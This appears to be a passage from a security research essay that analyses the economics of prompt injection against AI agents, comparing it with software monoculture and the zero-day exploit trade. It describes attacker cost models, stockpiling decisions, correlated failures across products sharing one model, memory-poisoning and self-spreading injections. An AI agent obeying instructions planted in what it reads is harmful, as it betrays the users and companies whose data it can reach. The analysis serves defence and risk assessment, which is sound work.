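*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains why the cost of finding victims protects people. An attacker who targets a whole population has to profit on average, so it isn't enough that some victims would be profitable. Suppose 1% of bank customers use their dog's name as a password, and a program can find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attacker gets into one account per million customers, and the search costs more than the account is worth.

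By the same reasoning, reusing an injection can lose money. If only 1% of deployments yield $200 and the rest yield nothing, the average gain is $2. Multiplying that by the success rate gives 74 cents, so an attacker who pays $4 per deployment loses money at any scale. If delivery were free, the attack would become profitable, but only after 67,568 deployments.

Uneven gains add risk even when the average stays high. Suppose one deployment in 1,000 is worth $200,000 and the others are worth nothing. The average gain is still $200 and the break-even point is still 715 deployments. But an attacker who stops there has a 77% chance of earning nothing. A 90% chance of at least one payoff requires about 6,200 deployments.

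An attacker could avoid this problem by choosing targets well, but that is difficult when good targets are rare. Herley shows that if a share *d* of targets is worth attacking and the attacker needs a share *T* of attacks to pay off, they need a sign that is *T*/*d* times as common among good targets as among bad ones. If one target in 10,000 is good and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the sign has to be 500 times as common. Some useful signs are public for AI products, such as open-source project settings that can reveal which agent a project uses and what triggers it. The value of the data an agent can reach is usually much harder to see from outside.

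Attackers also have to turn access into money. Thieves with stolen bank passwords depend on the few people who will pass the money on before the bank reverses the transfer. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million. If the attacker in the example could turn only 200 successes into money, they would earn at most $40,000, less than the cost of finding the injection. An agent that can make payments or place trades may remove a step for the attacker, but banks can still reverse many payments.

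Attackers also compete. Florêncio and Herley point out that if *m* attackers succeed against the same victim, each gets about 1/*m* of the gain. Suppose others copy the injection in the example without paying to discover it. Each copier profits as long as $74/*m* is more than $4, which allows up to 18 attackers. With 18, each would keep 11 cents per deployment after costs, and the discoverer would need 450,000 deployments to recover the $50,000. Easy copying therefore makes an injection more dangerous once it exists, but gives criminals less reason to pay to find one.

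These objections are strong for criminals who want money and must spend time or money on each target. They are weaker when one web page reaches every agent that reads it, because the attacker then spends nothing extra on worthless deployments. They also hardly apply to spies or saboteurs, for whom a single success may justify all the time and money spent finding the injection.

### Fixes and detection

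An injection stops working when someone fixes the flaw it relies on. Let *q* be the probability that any one use leads to a fix that blocks all later uses. The attacker gets a *k*th use only if none of the first *k* − 1 led to a fix, which has probability (1 − *q*)^(*k* − 1). Adding these probabilities over every *k* gives an expected total of 1/*q* uses. If one use in 1,000 leads to a fix, the attacker can expect 1,000 uses.

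Replacing *N* with 1/*q* in the profit formula shows that even a low detection rate can make the attack unprofitable. The attacker in the example makes money on average only if *q* is below ($74 − $4)/$50,000, or 0.14%. The attack would therefore lose money on average if the vendor learned of one use in every 700 and always fixed the flaw at once.

The supply of deployments and the chance of a fix also combine. With *N* reachable deployments, the expected number of uses is

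(1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*) / *q*

If the attacker can reach 1,000 deployments and *q* is 0.1%, this comes to about 632 uses. Either limit alone would leave an expected profit of $20,000, but together they produce a loss of about $5,700.

The calculation so far assumes that fixes are instant, but Google took four days to fix its Gemini CLI project after researchers reported the PromptPwnd flaw. With that delay, an attacker in the example could break even by reaching 179 deployments a day, even if someone noticed the first use. Slow fixes therefore help attackers who can reach many deployments quickly.

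Striking quickly also makes an attack easier to notice. Herley observes that an attack on millions of people is hard to hide and alerts both defenders and rival criminals. The probability *q* therefore probably differs between a burst of 1,000 uses and 1,000 uses spread over a year.

Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, studied a similar problem with packaged software. In their model, thieves exploit one flaw in a system that many organisations have installed, and are deterred mainly by the risk of getting caught. Schechter and Smith argue that organisations can protect themselves better by helping to protect each other. The same applies to deployments that share a model. A company that reports an injection raises *q* for everyone if the report leads to a fix beyond its own product. If the company only blocks the text in its own filter, the attacker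 can still use the injection against the other products.

### Using an injection widely or saving it

An attacker who has found a working injection has already spent *D*, so the discovery cost no longer affects what to do with it. The attacker can use it widely now, or keep it secret until they can reach a more valuable target.

Suppose wide use would bring in an amount *B* after per-deployment costs and would end in a fix. In the example, 1,000 deployments give *B* = $70,000. Suppose a target worth *H* may become reachable later, the injection has a probability *P* of still working by then, and tailoring it would cost *h*. If the attacker would use it only on that target, saving it pays when

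*P*(*rH* − *h*) > *B*

The attacker could also go on to use the injection widely after attacking the valuable target. If the first attack has a probability *u* of leaving the injection usable, the condition becomes

*P*(*rH* − *h* + *uB*) > *B*

The table uses the same success rate of 0.37, a tailoring cost of $5,000 and *u* = 0.9.

| Chance the injection survives the wait | Value needed with no wide use afterwards | Value needed with wide use afterwards |
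|---|---|---|
| 80% | $250,000 | about $80,000 |
| 30% | about $644,000 | about $474,000 |

Saving an injection for later makes sense only for a target worth hundreds or thousands of times as much as an ordinary one. An attacker who can already reach that target has no reason to wait and can attack it first.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, developed a more general version of this choice for governments that hold secret ways into other countries' computers. They call the chance that an unused weapon still works a year later its persistence, and the chance that it still works after use its stealth. The holder sees how much is at stake each year and uses the weapon only if the stakes reach a chosen threshold. Let *p* be the probability that they do, *G* the average gain when they do, *w* the value today of a dollar next year, *S* the stealth and *P* the persistence.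 The value *W* of the weapon is then

*W* = *p*(*G* + *wSW*) + (1 − *p*)*wPW*

which gives

*W* = *pG* / (1 − *wP* + *pw*(*P* − *S*))

In their example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, stealth is half of persistence, and *w* is 0.9. If persistence is 0.8, the best policy is to wait for a roll of at least 3. The holder then uses the weapon in two thirds of years and gains an average of 4.5 per use, which makes the weapon worth 5.77. If persistence is 0.1, the best policy is to use the weapon at once, whatever the roll.

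Waiting is most worthwhile when persistence is high, stealth is low and a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev note that criminals who sell stolen card details face roughly constant stakes, so they should use what they have immediately and for as long as it works.

In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that "stakes" is too vague to measure and that the formula ignores losses, such as the diplomatic damage when a victim discovers the attack. They include losses in their own formula and find that if gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, the holder should either use the weapon at once or never use it. Their formula applies the risk of losing the weapon during the wait only to the first gain. With constant gains and losses, the rule still holds if the risk applies to all later gains and losses too, because waiting then multiplies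 the whole payoff by a number below one, which can't improve a positive payoff.

Persistence is probably the weakest part of the case for saving injections. Axelrod and Iliev put it close to 1 for some browser flaws, because other people independently rediscovered only 3% to 5% of them in three years. But an injection can stop working when the developer replaces the model, even if nobody else has found it. In the Gemini and GPT replays, more than 60% of the attacks that worked on the older model failed on the newer one. Cheap automated searches also make it more likely that someone else will find a similar injection first and report it.

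An attacker can save a large collection of injections instead of one, to reduce the risk that a change of model leaves them with none that work. Saving injections also works better against a company that runs downloaded weights and rarely replaces them. The attacker can test on an identical copy of the model without alerting anyone, and the injections are likely to last longer.

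## Comparison with software monoculture

An attacker who reuses an injection benefits from having many similar targets, and many of those targets may fail at once. Security researchers argued about the same danger in the early 2000s, when most personal computers ran Microsoft Windows. They called this uniformity monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

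### The case against Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance had become a danger to society. Windows made up 94% of the client software sold to US consumers in 2002, and another estimate put its market share above 97%. A trade association that had long opposed Microsoft's market power published the report, though the seven authors reached their conclusions independently.

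Their main worry was cascade failure, in which each computer that an attack takes over goes on to attack others. Nimda and Slammer were worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, and they spread quickly because the next computer was likely to run the same vulnerable software. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but a spare with the same flaw is vulnerable to the same worm, so a backup is likely to survive only if it is a different kind of computer.

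Geer and colleagues also argued that Windows had unusually many flaws. They put its code at 4 to 6 times the size of competing systems, assumed that complexity grows with the square of code size, and concluded that Windows should have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. The estimate relies on a rough rule of thumb. The argument is also separate from the one about monoculture, since a rare operating system can be just as badly written.

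"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" (2003) recommended that no operating system run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government. It also called on governments to force Microsoft to publish its technical interfaces and offer Office on other systems, such as Linux, so that customers could leave more easily. It saw little value in splitting the company in two, because that would only create two monopolies.

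Geer was chief technology officer at @stake, a security company whose customers included Microsoft. The day after the report came out, @stake announced that it had dismissed Geer, and dated the dismissal to the day before publication. In Fisher (2003), *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal*, both companies deny that Microsoft had any part in the dismissal, and Geer says the truth "will be forever impossible to ascertain".

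### The same average with a different worst week

If 1,000 products each have a 1% chance of compromise in a given week, the expected number compromised that week is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, whether or not the failures are related.

If 1,000 products each have a 1% chance of being compromised in a given week and the failures are independent, about 10 are compromised each week, with a standard deviation of about 3. More than 20 are compromised in only about 0.15% of weeks, and the chance that all 1,000 are compromised in the same week is 0.01^1,000, which is effectively zero. If one shared flaw exposes either all the products or none, all 1,000 are compromised in 1% of weeks and none in the rest. The chance that all are compromised in at least one week of a year is then 1 − 0.99^52, or 41%.

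Real products are somewhere in between. If *N* products each fail with probability *p*, and every pair has a correlation of *ρ* (0 for independent failures, 1 for fully shared ones), the variance of the number of failures is

*Np*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

A weak correlation between products can matter a lot when there are many of them. With a thousand products, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 10.4.

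Shared failures matter to insurers because they must be able to pay claims in the worst week. Suppose an insurer pays $1 million for each compromise and collects $12 million a week in premiums. It expects to pay out $10 million a week whether failures are independent or fully shared. Claims exceed $20 million in only 0.15% of weeks if failures are independent, but the insurer needs $1 billion for a single week if they are fully shared. Saving that much from premiums would take 84 weeks, and there is a 57% chance that a shared failure happens before then.

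Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says in Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's faulty agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure further up the supply chain. The insurer Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could affect many customers simultaneously. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* reports that another insurer, WR Berkley, proposed excluding every claim that results from the use of AI. These concerns apply to all kinds of AI failure, not only prompt injections.

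Another reason for regulators to care is that firms can often stand in for each other. Customers can switch to another payment company if ten out of a thousand stop working, but not if all thousand do. Each failure therefore does more harm when more firms fail. If harm grew with the square of the number of failures, for example, the fully shared case would be 91 times as harmful on average as the independent one.

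The example assumes that monoculture leaves the average unchanged, which both sides of the Windows debate would have disputed. The technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) described a "monoculture penalty" that arises because attackers prefer common products and because an infection spreads faster when most of the machines it tries to infect are vulnerable. Defenders of uniformity replied that it could lower the average, because experts can look after one system better than many.

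### How much diversity helps, and what it costs

Schneier, who co-wrote the report, criticised its argument in 2010 in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*. He objected that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and antivirus programs, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity also takes money and expertise, he argued, and one system locked down by experts can be safer than two managed by less skilled staff. He added that "two is little better than one", whereas diversity in nature comes from hundreds of varieties.

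To test that last objection, suppose the thousand products are divided equally among several systems, and each system has an independent 1% chance per week of a flaw that exposes every product running it. On average, ten products are still compromised each week.

| Systems | Products lost if one system falls | Chance that at least one falls | Chance that all fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
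| 2 | 500 | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | about 333 | 3% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 |

Two systems are much better than one at preventing total collapse, but they double the chance of losing at least half the products. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to lose everything than to lose half. More systems would help further, but Bradner (2004) doubted that anyone could find more than three suitable operating systems for personal computers. A column in Communications of the ACM added that the available systems were not fundamentally different, because their developers had learned from each other and programmers tend to overlook the same situations.

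The table also treats flaws as random events, while attackers choose what to look for. Cowan (2003) argued in *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness* that beating two different systems takes an attacker about twice the effort of beating one, and that defending both also takes about twice the effort.

Having to find a separate injection for each model deters an attacker only if each model has few deployments. In the earlier example, an injection cost $50,000 to find and earned $70 per deployment, so an attacker made $20,000 from 1,000 deployments. If those deployments were split evenly between two models and no injection worked on both, each group would bring in only $35,000, less than the cost of finding an injection for it. With 10,000 deployments, the attacker could pay for two injections and still make $600,000 instead of $650,000.

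In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith also stressed cost in his reply to Geer. He argued that companies standardise to save on buying, running and maintaining computers, and that they would have to rewrite their own applications for each new system. He pointed out that an airline doesn't fly as many types of aircraft as possible just in case a design fault grounds one of them.

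The airline comparison applies to a single company, which bears the cost of its own grounded fleet. It is less reassuring for a whole country, where every airline might sensibly choose the same aircraft and one fault could then ground them all. Geer and colleagues asked for government rules because they thought the market would not correct this by itself.

Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, opposed such "forced diversity" in a 2004 debate with Geer. As Fisher (2004) reports in *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*, Charney pointed out that Slammer infected a tiny fraction of 1% of the machines on the internet, but its traffic measurably affected the network. If so few machines can do so much harm, he argued, the world would need millions of operating systems, not two. This argument is strong for worms that flood a shared network but weaker for injections,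 because an agent that leaks one company's files doesn't usually slow down other companies' agents.

### Which attacks diversity stops

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) argued that the usual view of monoculture is too simple. (This is Fred Schneider, not Bruce Schneier.) They had earlier run a workshop on the US Air Force's plan to give all its new desktop computers nearly identical software. The workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), divides attacks into three classes. The last column of the table adds the closest case involving prompt injections.

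| Attack | What it exploits | Effect of making systems identical | Similar case with injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in setting up a system | Helps, because experts can check one set-up carefully | A GitHub project turns off the check on who can trigger its agent |
| Technology | Errors in the software | Hurts, because one attack works everywhere | A model obeys instructions in an email |
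| Trust | One system's trust in another | Helps, because there are fewer different ways in | An agent relies on a document that a hijacked agent wrote |

Trust attacks can make diversity harmful. Suppose ten computers trust each other completely, so an attacker who controls one controls them all. If they are identical, they have a 1% chance of being compromised in a given week. If they are all different and each has an independent 1% chance, the chance that at least one is compromised, and therefore all ten, is 9.6%.

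Birman and Schneider recommended combining a monoculture with automated diversity, which randomly changes small details of each copy of a program, such as where it stores data in memory. Each copy still does the same job, but an attack that depends on those details usually crashes the program instead of taking it over. This protection can fail by chance, and a crash can itself be serious.

According to the workshop report, automated diversity couldn't stop attacks that exploit what an interface is designed to do. A prompt injection is close to this kind of attack, since it is ordinary language in a channel meant to carry language. Rearranging a program's memory doesn't change how the model interprets a sentence. Useful differences between deployments would have to affect how the model interprets outside text, or what it can do after following an injected instruction.

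### Shared algorithms that make the same mistakes

More recent research uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Most of this research concerns errors in decisions about people, not attacks.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the remaining candidate it ranks highest. If the errors in the rankings meet two conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does best to use it, even though the firms would hire better people on average if neither did.

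Separate rankings can lead to better hires because a second independent ranking adds information. When two firms hire from a shared list, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, but when they use separate lists that disagree about the best candidate, it gets its own first choice, who is better on average. The result doesn't depend on an attacker or an unexpected event. Similarly, in security, every developer may sensibly choose the model that best resists injection, and the group may still end up with more failures in common. But the theorem is about the quality of hires and doesn't show how often developers' choices would have this effect.

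In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether systems built from shared parts fail the same people. They divided the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance.

The same measure works for injections. With two models, it equals the transfer rate divided by the base rate. In the TRAP benchmark, this ratio was 4.4 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

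In Bommasani and colleagues' experiments, training systems on exactly the same data generally made their failures overlap more. Building them on a shared model gave mixed results. On two image tasks, the failures of systems built on a shared model overlapped less than those of systems trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. On four language tasks, overlap was highest when the researchers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top. But changing all the model's weights gave about as much overlap as changing only 0.08% of them.

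These results are a reason not to predict shared failures from the proportion of identical weights. They are weaker evidence about how scaffolds affect injections, because the researchers adapted models by training rather than by changing prompts or tools, and counted ordinary classification errors.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, defend monoculture against several objections, including the worry that a shared hiring algorithm will shut some people out of every job. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. Even if all firms rank candidates in the same order, a firm still has to hire its second choice when its first has taken another job. They consider it a stronger objection that separate algorithms gather more information, but show that a single algorithm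 that pools this information can do as well or better.

Hedden and Raghavan's reply about jobs doesn't apply to prompt injections, because a candidate who is hired leaves the market, whereas an injection that works against one product can be used again on others. They recognise this kind of exception, noting that the same actor could win every film award.

Hedden and Raghavan's discussion of gaming is the part of their paper closest to security. Candidates game an algorithm when they raise their score without becoming better at the job. A single algorithm gives all such candidates the same target, but when there are many algorithms, a candidate can still pick one and game it. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture could make gaming either more or less attractive. An attacker with a prompt injection similarly chooses between targeting a common model and targeting a valuable product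 that runs a rarer one.

### Identical weights in different scaffolds

Products that share a model still have different scaffolds, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also includes monitoring and human operators as parts of the system. Schneier's objection that Windows computers differ in their surroundings is therefore probably stronger for these products. A firewall is outside the operating system, but a system prompt is part of the model's input, so it can change whether the model follows an injection. In the most extreme measured case, the same injection worked almost every time on one scaffold and never on another.

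The Storm worm's infection rate of 1% or less counts every machine the worm failed to reach as uninfected, while the injection experiments put the text where the agent was likely to read it. Storm's low rate therefore doesn't show that injections spread better between products than worms did between computers.

Using different language models may give less protection than using different operating systems did. A worm written for Windows generally can't infect a Linux computer, but most of the TRAP attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on each of the other five models. Limiting each model to half of all deployments would therefore probably protect less than the limit Geer and colleagues proposed for operating systems. It would also be hard to enforce, since nobody publishes how many deployments each model has.

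### Success by probability

*Benchmarking LLAMA Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 For LLM Applications* (2026) contrasts older software with language models, whose security risks arise partly from their probabilistic nature. A worm usually succeeds whenever it reaches a computer with the flaw it exploits, but an injection may work on one attempt and fail on the next.

This makes each attack less certain, but the total number of successes across many attacks is still predictable. Suppose an injection reaches 1,000 deployments and has an independent 37% chance of working on each. The attacker can expect about 370 successes and will almost always get between 320 and 420. An insurer that covers all the affected companies would face hundreds of claims at once, even though no single company can know beforehand whether it will be hit.

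Repeating the attack compromises more deployments only if the result on a given deployment can vary between attempts. If every deployment has a 37% chance of being compromised on each attempt, three attempts compromise about 750 of the 1,000. If the injection always works on 370 deployments and never on the rest, further attempts compromise no more. The experiments suggest a mixture of the two, because reruns on the same model often gave different results and some scaffolds resisted an injection every time.

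### Spread through what agents read

Worms like Slammer spread by sending copies of themselves to other computers across the network. A prompt injection takes effect only when an agent reads it. Most of the injections in real products did not copy themselves, so the agents they compromised did not spread them further. These injections could still reach many agents if those agents all read the same page, but the number of readers limited the damage.

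A self-copying injection would behave more like a worm. Suppose each compromised agent writes something that *m* other agents read, a share *s* of those agents run the vulnerable model, and the injection works on a share *r* of them. Each compromised agent then compromises, on average,

*R* = *m* × *s* × *r*

others. If *R* is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an average of 1/(1 − *R*) victims, including the first. If *R* is above 1, it can keep growing until it runs out of vulnerable agents. With *m* = 5, *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.37, *R* is 0.93 and the average outbreak has about 13 victims. Once the vulnerable model's share passes 54%, *R* is greater than 1.

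This is why a small increase in a product's share can matter so much. *The Evolution of Security* (Geer, ACM Queue) cites simulations in which the risk of general collapse jumped when about 40% of computers were alike. The threshold for agents depends on how much they read of each other's work, so there is no reason to expect it to be the same. It would be lower if injections transferred between models. If the injection in the example worked on 20% of the agents that run other models, *R* would be 1.4 instead of 0.93.

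So far there are only early signs of such spread. The injection in Copilot for Word could copy itself into new documents, but only when a user asked Copilot to write from an infected one. F5's *AI capabilities are advancing faster than AI security* describes ZombieAgent, an attack that the security company Radware disclosed in January 2026. The attack stored instructions in the long-term memory of OpenAI's Deep Research agent, so a single malicious message could have a lasting effect. F5 also says the attack can spread by itself, but it targeted one vendor's agent, and persisting in that agent's memory is not the same as spreading to other agents.

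### One provider for every product

When the Slammer worm struck, a patch for the flaw it used had been available for six months. Geer and colleagues explained that many ordinary users didn't know how to install patches, while operators of critical systems were afraid that a patch would break something. The provider of a hosted model can avoid much of this delay by changing the model on its own servers. Companies that run downloaded weights are closer to the position of Windows users in 2003, because each has to install the new version itself.

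Having many identical copies can also help with detection. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that independent copies of the same program watch for attacks and warn each other when they detect one. A model provider is well placed to do something similar, because attacks on any product that uses its hosted model pass through its servers. But it may not know which attacks succeeded, since it doesn't necessarily see what each product's tools did afterwards.

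Central control also creates a risk. If an update makes a hosted model easier to inject, every product that receives the update becomes more vulnerable at about the same time, even if its developer changed nothing.

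## Comparison with the reuse of software exploits

A monoculture gives an attacker many similar targets, but the attacker still needs a method that works on them. In ordinary software this is an exploit, code that uses a flaw in a program to do something the computer's owner doesn't want, such as stealing files. Like an injection, an exploit can take a lot of work to find but is often easy to copy. Criminals, governments and companies have traded exploits for years, and researchers have measured how long exploits last and how often two people find the same flaw.

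### From a secret to a product

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's vendor has not yet publicly fixed. Someone who finds one can report it, use it or sell it. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) describes a secretive but legal market in which specialised firms sell exploits for zero-days to confidential clients.

A buyer may pay extra for exclusive access to an exploit, because each additional user makes it more likely that someone notices an attack and the vendor fixes the flaw. If a sole buyer can expect 1,000 uses before a fix, ten buyers who use the exploit equally often can expect 100 each.

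Once a fix is out, an exploit's owner has much less reason to keep it secret. Many people still haven't installed the update, so the owner can sell the exploit to as many buyers as possible. Criminals often buy these exploits in an exploit kit, a package that runs on a web server. When someone visits a page connected to the server, the kit checks the visitor's browser, plugins and operating system, and sends an exploit that fits.

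Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012), in *Manufacturing Compromise*, studied 77,000 malicious web addresses and ran the programs they tried to install on visitors' computers. Exploit kits were spreading at least 32 families of malicious software, and one kit, Blackhole, accounted for 29% of the addresses. Criminals could buy a kit or rent a server on which the kit's author kept the exploits up to date. Renters only had to choose what to install and attract victims, and they could use other services to attract them.

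The domains that served the exploits lasted a median of only 2.5 hours, but the kits kept operating because criminals could move the same exploits to a new domain.

The people who sold exploit kits did little of the original research. Dark Reading's *Attackers Crib Exploit Code, But Net Benefit For Defenders* (2013) describes an analysis of 18 exploits from the 20 leading kits. The crucial code in each exploit came from a researcher's publication, a security company's blog post or an earlier espionage attack.

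### An iPhone exploit kit with three owners

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) follows a kit of iPhone exploits as it passed between very different users within a year.

| When Google saw it | Who used it | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | A customer of a surveillance company | A few chosen targets |
| Summer 2025 | A suspected Russian espionage group | Selected iPhone users who visited hacked Ukrainian websites |
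| End of 2025 | Criminals operating from China | Any iPhone user who visited their fake finance websites |

The criminals used the kit to steal cryptocurrency. It contained 23 exploits, which formed five complete attacks on iPhones running versions of iOS released from September 2019 to December 2023. Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands, but thinks there is an active market in "second hand" zero-day exploits.

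By the time Google saw the Coruna exploit kit in use, Apple had fixed all the flaws it relied on, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). The first exploit Google identified used a flaw that Apple had fixed in January 2024, more than a year earlier. The kit was still valuable because it worked on phones whose owners hadn't updated them.

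A second case involved newer flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) reports that, from November 2025, several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups used the same set of iPhone exploits in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. One of the users was the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna. After compromising the phones, the groups installed different spyware.

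One group's copy of DarkSword contained an error that caused it to select the wrong exploit for some phones. It also did not account for a version of iOS that had been out for two months. Google takes this as a sign that someone had written the code months before the group obtained or used it. If so, the group was using an advanced attack without fully checking that it worked.

### What happens after disclosure

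Bilge and Dumitras studied how attackers' use of a flaw changes when it becomes public. Their data came from the antivirus company Symantec and included records of the programs that people had downloaded on 11 million computers. They took malicious files that exploited known flaws and searched the records for earlier downloads of the same files. They found 18 flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, that attackers had used before disclosure. Nobody had previously reported such early use for 11 of them.

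The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. For 15 of the 18 flaws, they reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw.

The size of the increase is uncertain because the two counts measure different things. The count before disclosure covers downloads of files that Symantec later recognised as malicious, so it omits malicious files that nobody identified. The count after disclosure covers detections by antivirus software. The true increase is therefore probably smaller than the measured one, but the difference in counting is unlikely to explain a rise of several orders of magnitude.

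Injections have not shown the same pattern so far. Google's scan of public web pages found little sign that anyone was using published data-theft prompts. One likely reason is that vendors can fix hosted products for all customers at once, which leaves few outdated copies to attack. Another is that criminals may not yet know how to make money from injections.

### How long exploits last

The best evidence on secret exploits comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the research organisation RAND. It used data from a private group of exploit developers on more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after the group found the flaws. About a quarter lasted less than 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

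In a typical year, outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's collection, and 40% over the whole 14 years. Both figures are probably too low, because Ablon and Bogart couldn't count people who found a flaw and kept it secret.

Others in the exploit trade report much shorter lifespans. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, says the average is closer to one year and the maximum is three. Part of the disagreement may come from how people obtain exploits. Exploits that the group in the RAND study bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average. A seller still knows about the flaw and may have told other customers. Sellers may also prefer to sell exploits that they don't expect to last.

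### Attackers who avoid new work

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, cite earlier findings that mass attacks involve only about 100 of 50,000 reported software flaws. They attribute this to the effort of building an exploit. If an attacker already has one that works, a new one helps only with computers the first can't compromise.

Suppose a new exploit would let an attacker reach a share *g* of *N* computers that their existing exploits can't. Each of these computers earns the attacker *r* per year until its owner installs a fix. If owners install fixes at a rate *λ* and the attacker discounts future income at a rate *δ*, the new exploit brings in

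*rNg* / (*λ* + *δ*)

over its lifetime. Building it pays only if this is more than it costs.

For example, suppose there are a million computers, each worth $1 a year to the attacker, and 90% of owners install the fix within six months, which makes *λ* about 4.6 per year. With a discount rate of 10%, an exploit that adds 300,000 computers brings in about $64,000, while one that adds 100,000 brings in about $21,000. If each would cost $50,000 to build, only the first is worth building. A second exploit for a version that the attacker can already break adds no computers, so it is never profitable.

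Allodi and colleagues tested these ideas on Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers over up to three years. They compared pairs of attacks on similar computers. For all four types of software, the most common result was that the later attack used the same flaw as the earlier one. Even when the two attacks were 1,000 days apart, they used the same exploit about 20% of the time.

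The model also predicts that attackers will rarely use a second flaw in the same version of a program. The results supported this for browser plugins, were unclear for server software, and contradicted it for Internet Explorer. Allodi and colleagues traced the last result to one pair of flaws. The exploit for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so it took almost no effort to make. This explanation fits the theory, but they found it only after seeing the result.

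Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations for the overall pattern are possible. Perhaps only a few people have the skill to write exploits, or attackers have trouble finding suppliers for the parts of an attack. The data can't rule these out.

An earlier version of *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) found that an exploit typically lasted two years before a new one replaced it. How often new exploits appeared depended on how often the software changed, not on how long attackers had known about a flaw.

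Attackers can replace old exploits much faster when switching takes little effort. *Office bugs on the rise* (2018) reports that old exploits for Microsoft Office had been popular for a couple of years, but in early 2018, 96% of attacks with Office exploits used flaws no more than a year old. Three new exploit builders, tools that produce ready-made exploits, accounted for about 75% of the attacks.

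Injections may be closer to these exceptions than to the general rule. Automated systems such as PIMiner can find new strategies cheaply, and a language model can rewrite an existing text for almost nothing. An attacker may therefore have little reason to rely on one injection per model. Allodi and colleagues suggest that blocking the one exploit in wide use can protect a piece of software from most mass attacks. Blocking one injection would be less effective if attackers can easily switch to another.

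### Six differences between exploits and injections

| Property | Exploits | Injections |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Often years, and longer on computers without the fix | Many stop working when the developer replaces the model |
| Reliability | Can be high on a matching version | Often fail when repeated on the same model |
| Portability | Good within a range of versions, usually none outside it | Partial, but can extend to other developers' models |
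| Exposure through use | Zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure | Not measured, but the text is readable wherever it remains |
| Copying | Can require expert analysis | Requires only copying the text |
| Rediscovery | About 5.7% a year in one collection | Not measured, but probably common for templates |

Software flaws disappear slowly because each owner has to install the fix, so Coruna could keep infecting old iPhones for years. Injections against hosted models don't last as long. Most of those that researchers replayed failed after the provider replaced the model. Injections against products that run downloaded weights can last longer, because each operator has to install the new model.

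The weakness that makes prompt injection possible lasts much longer than most individual injections. A patch usually removes a software flaw for good, but no update has yet stopped models from sometimes following instructions in text they should treat as data.

A good exploit for the right version of a program can work almost every time, while a prompt injection that has worked once may fail on the next attempt. Overall success rates can hide this difference. Grier and colleagues mention screenshots of the Blackhole exploit kit's control panel that show it infecting only 9% to 14% of visitors, but those figures include visitors whose software had no flaw the kit could use.

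An exploit kit can also check a target before attacking. Coruna stopped if the phone was in Lockdown Mode, a stricter security setting, or if the user was browsing privately. An attacker using prompt injection can sometimes tell which agent is visiting a page, but usually has to try the injection to find out whether the model will obey it. Each failed attempt leaves text that someone might find.

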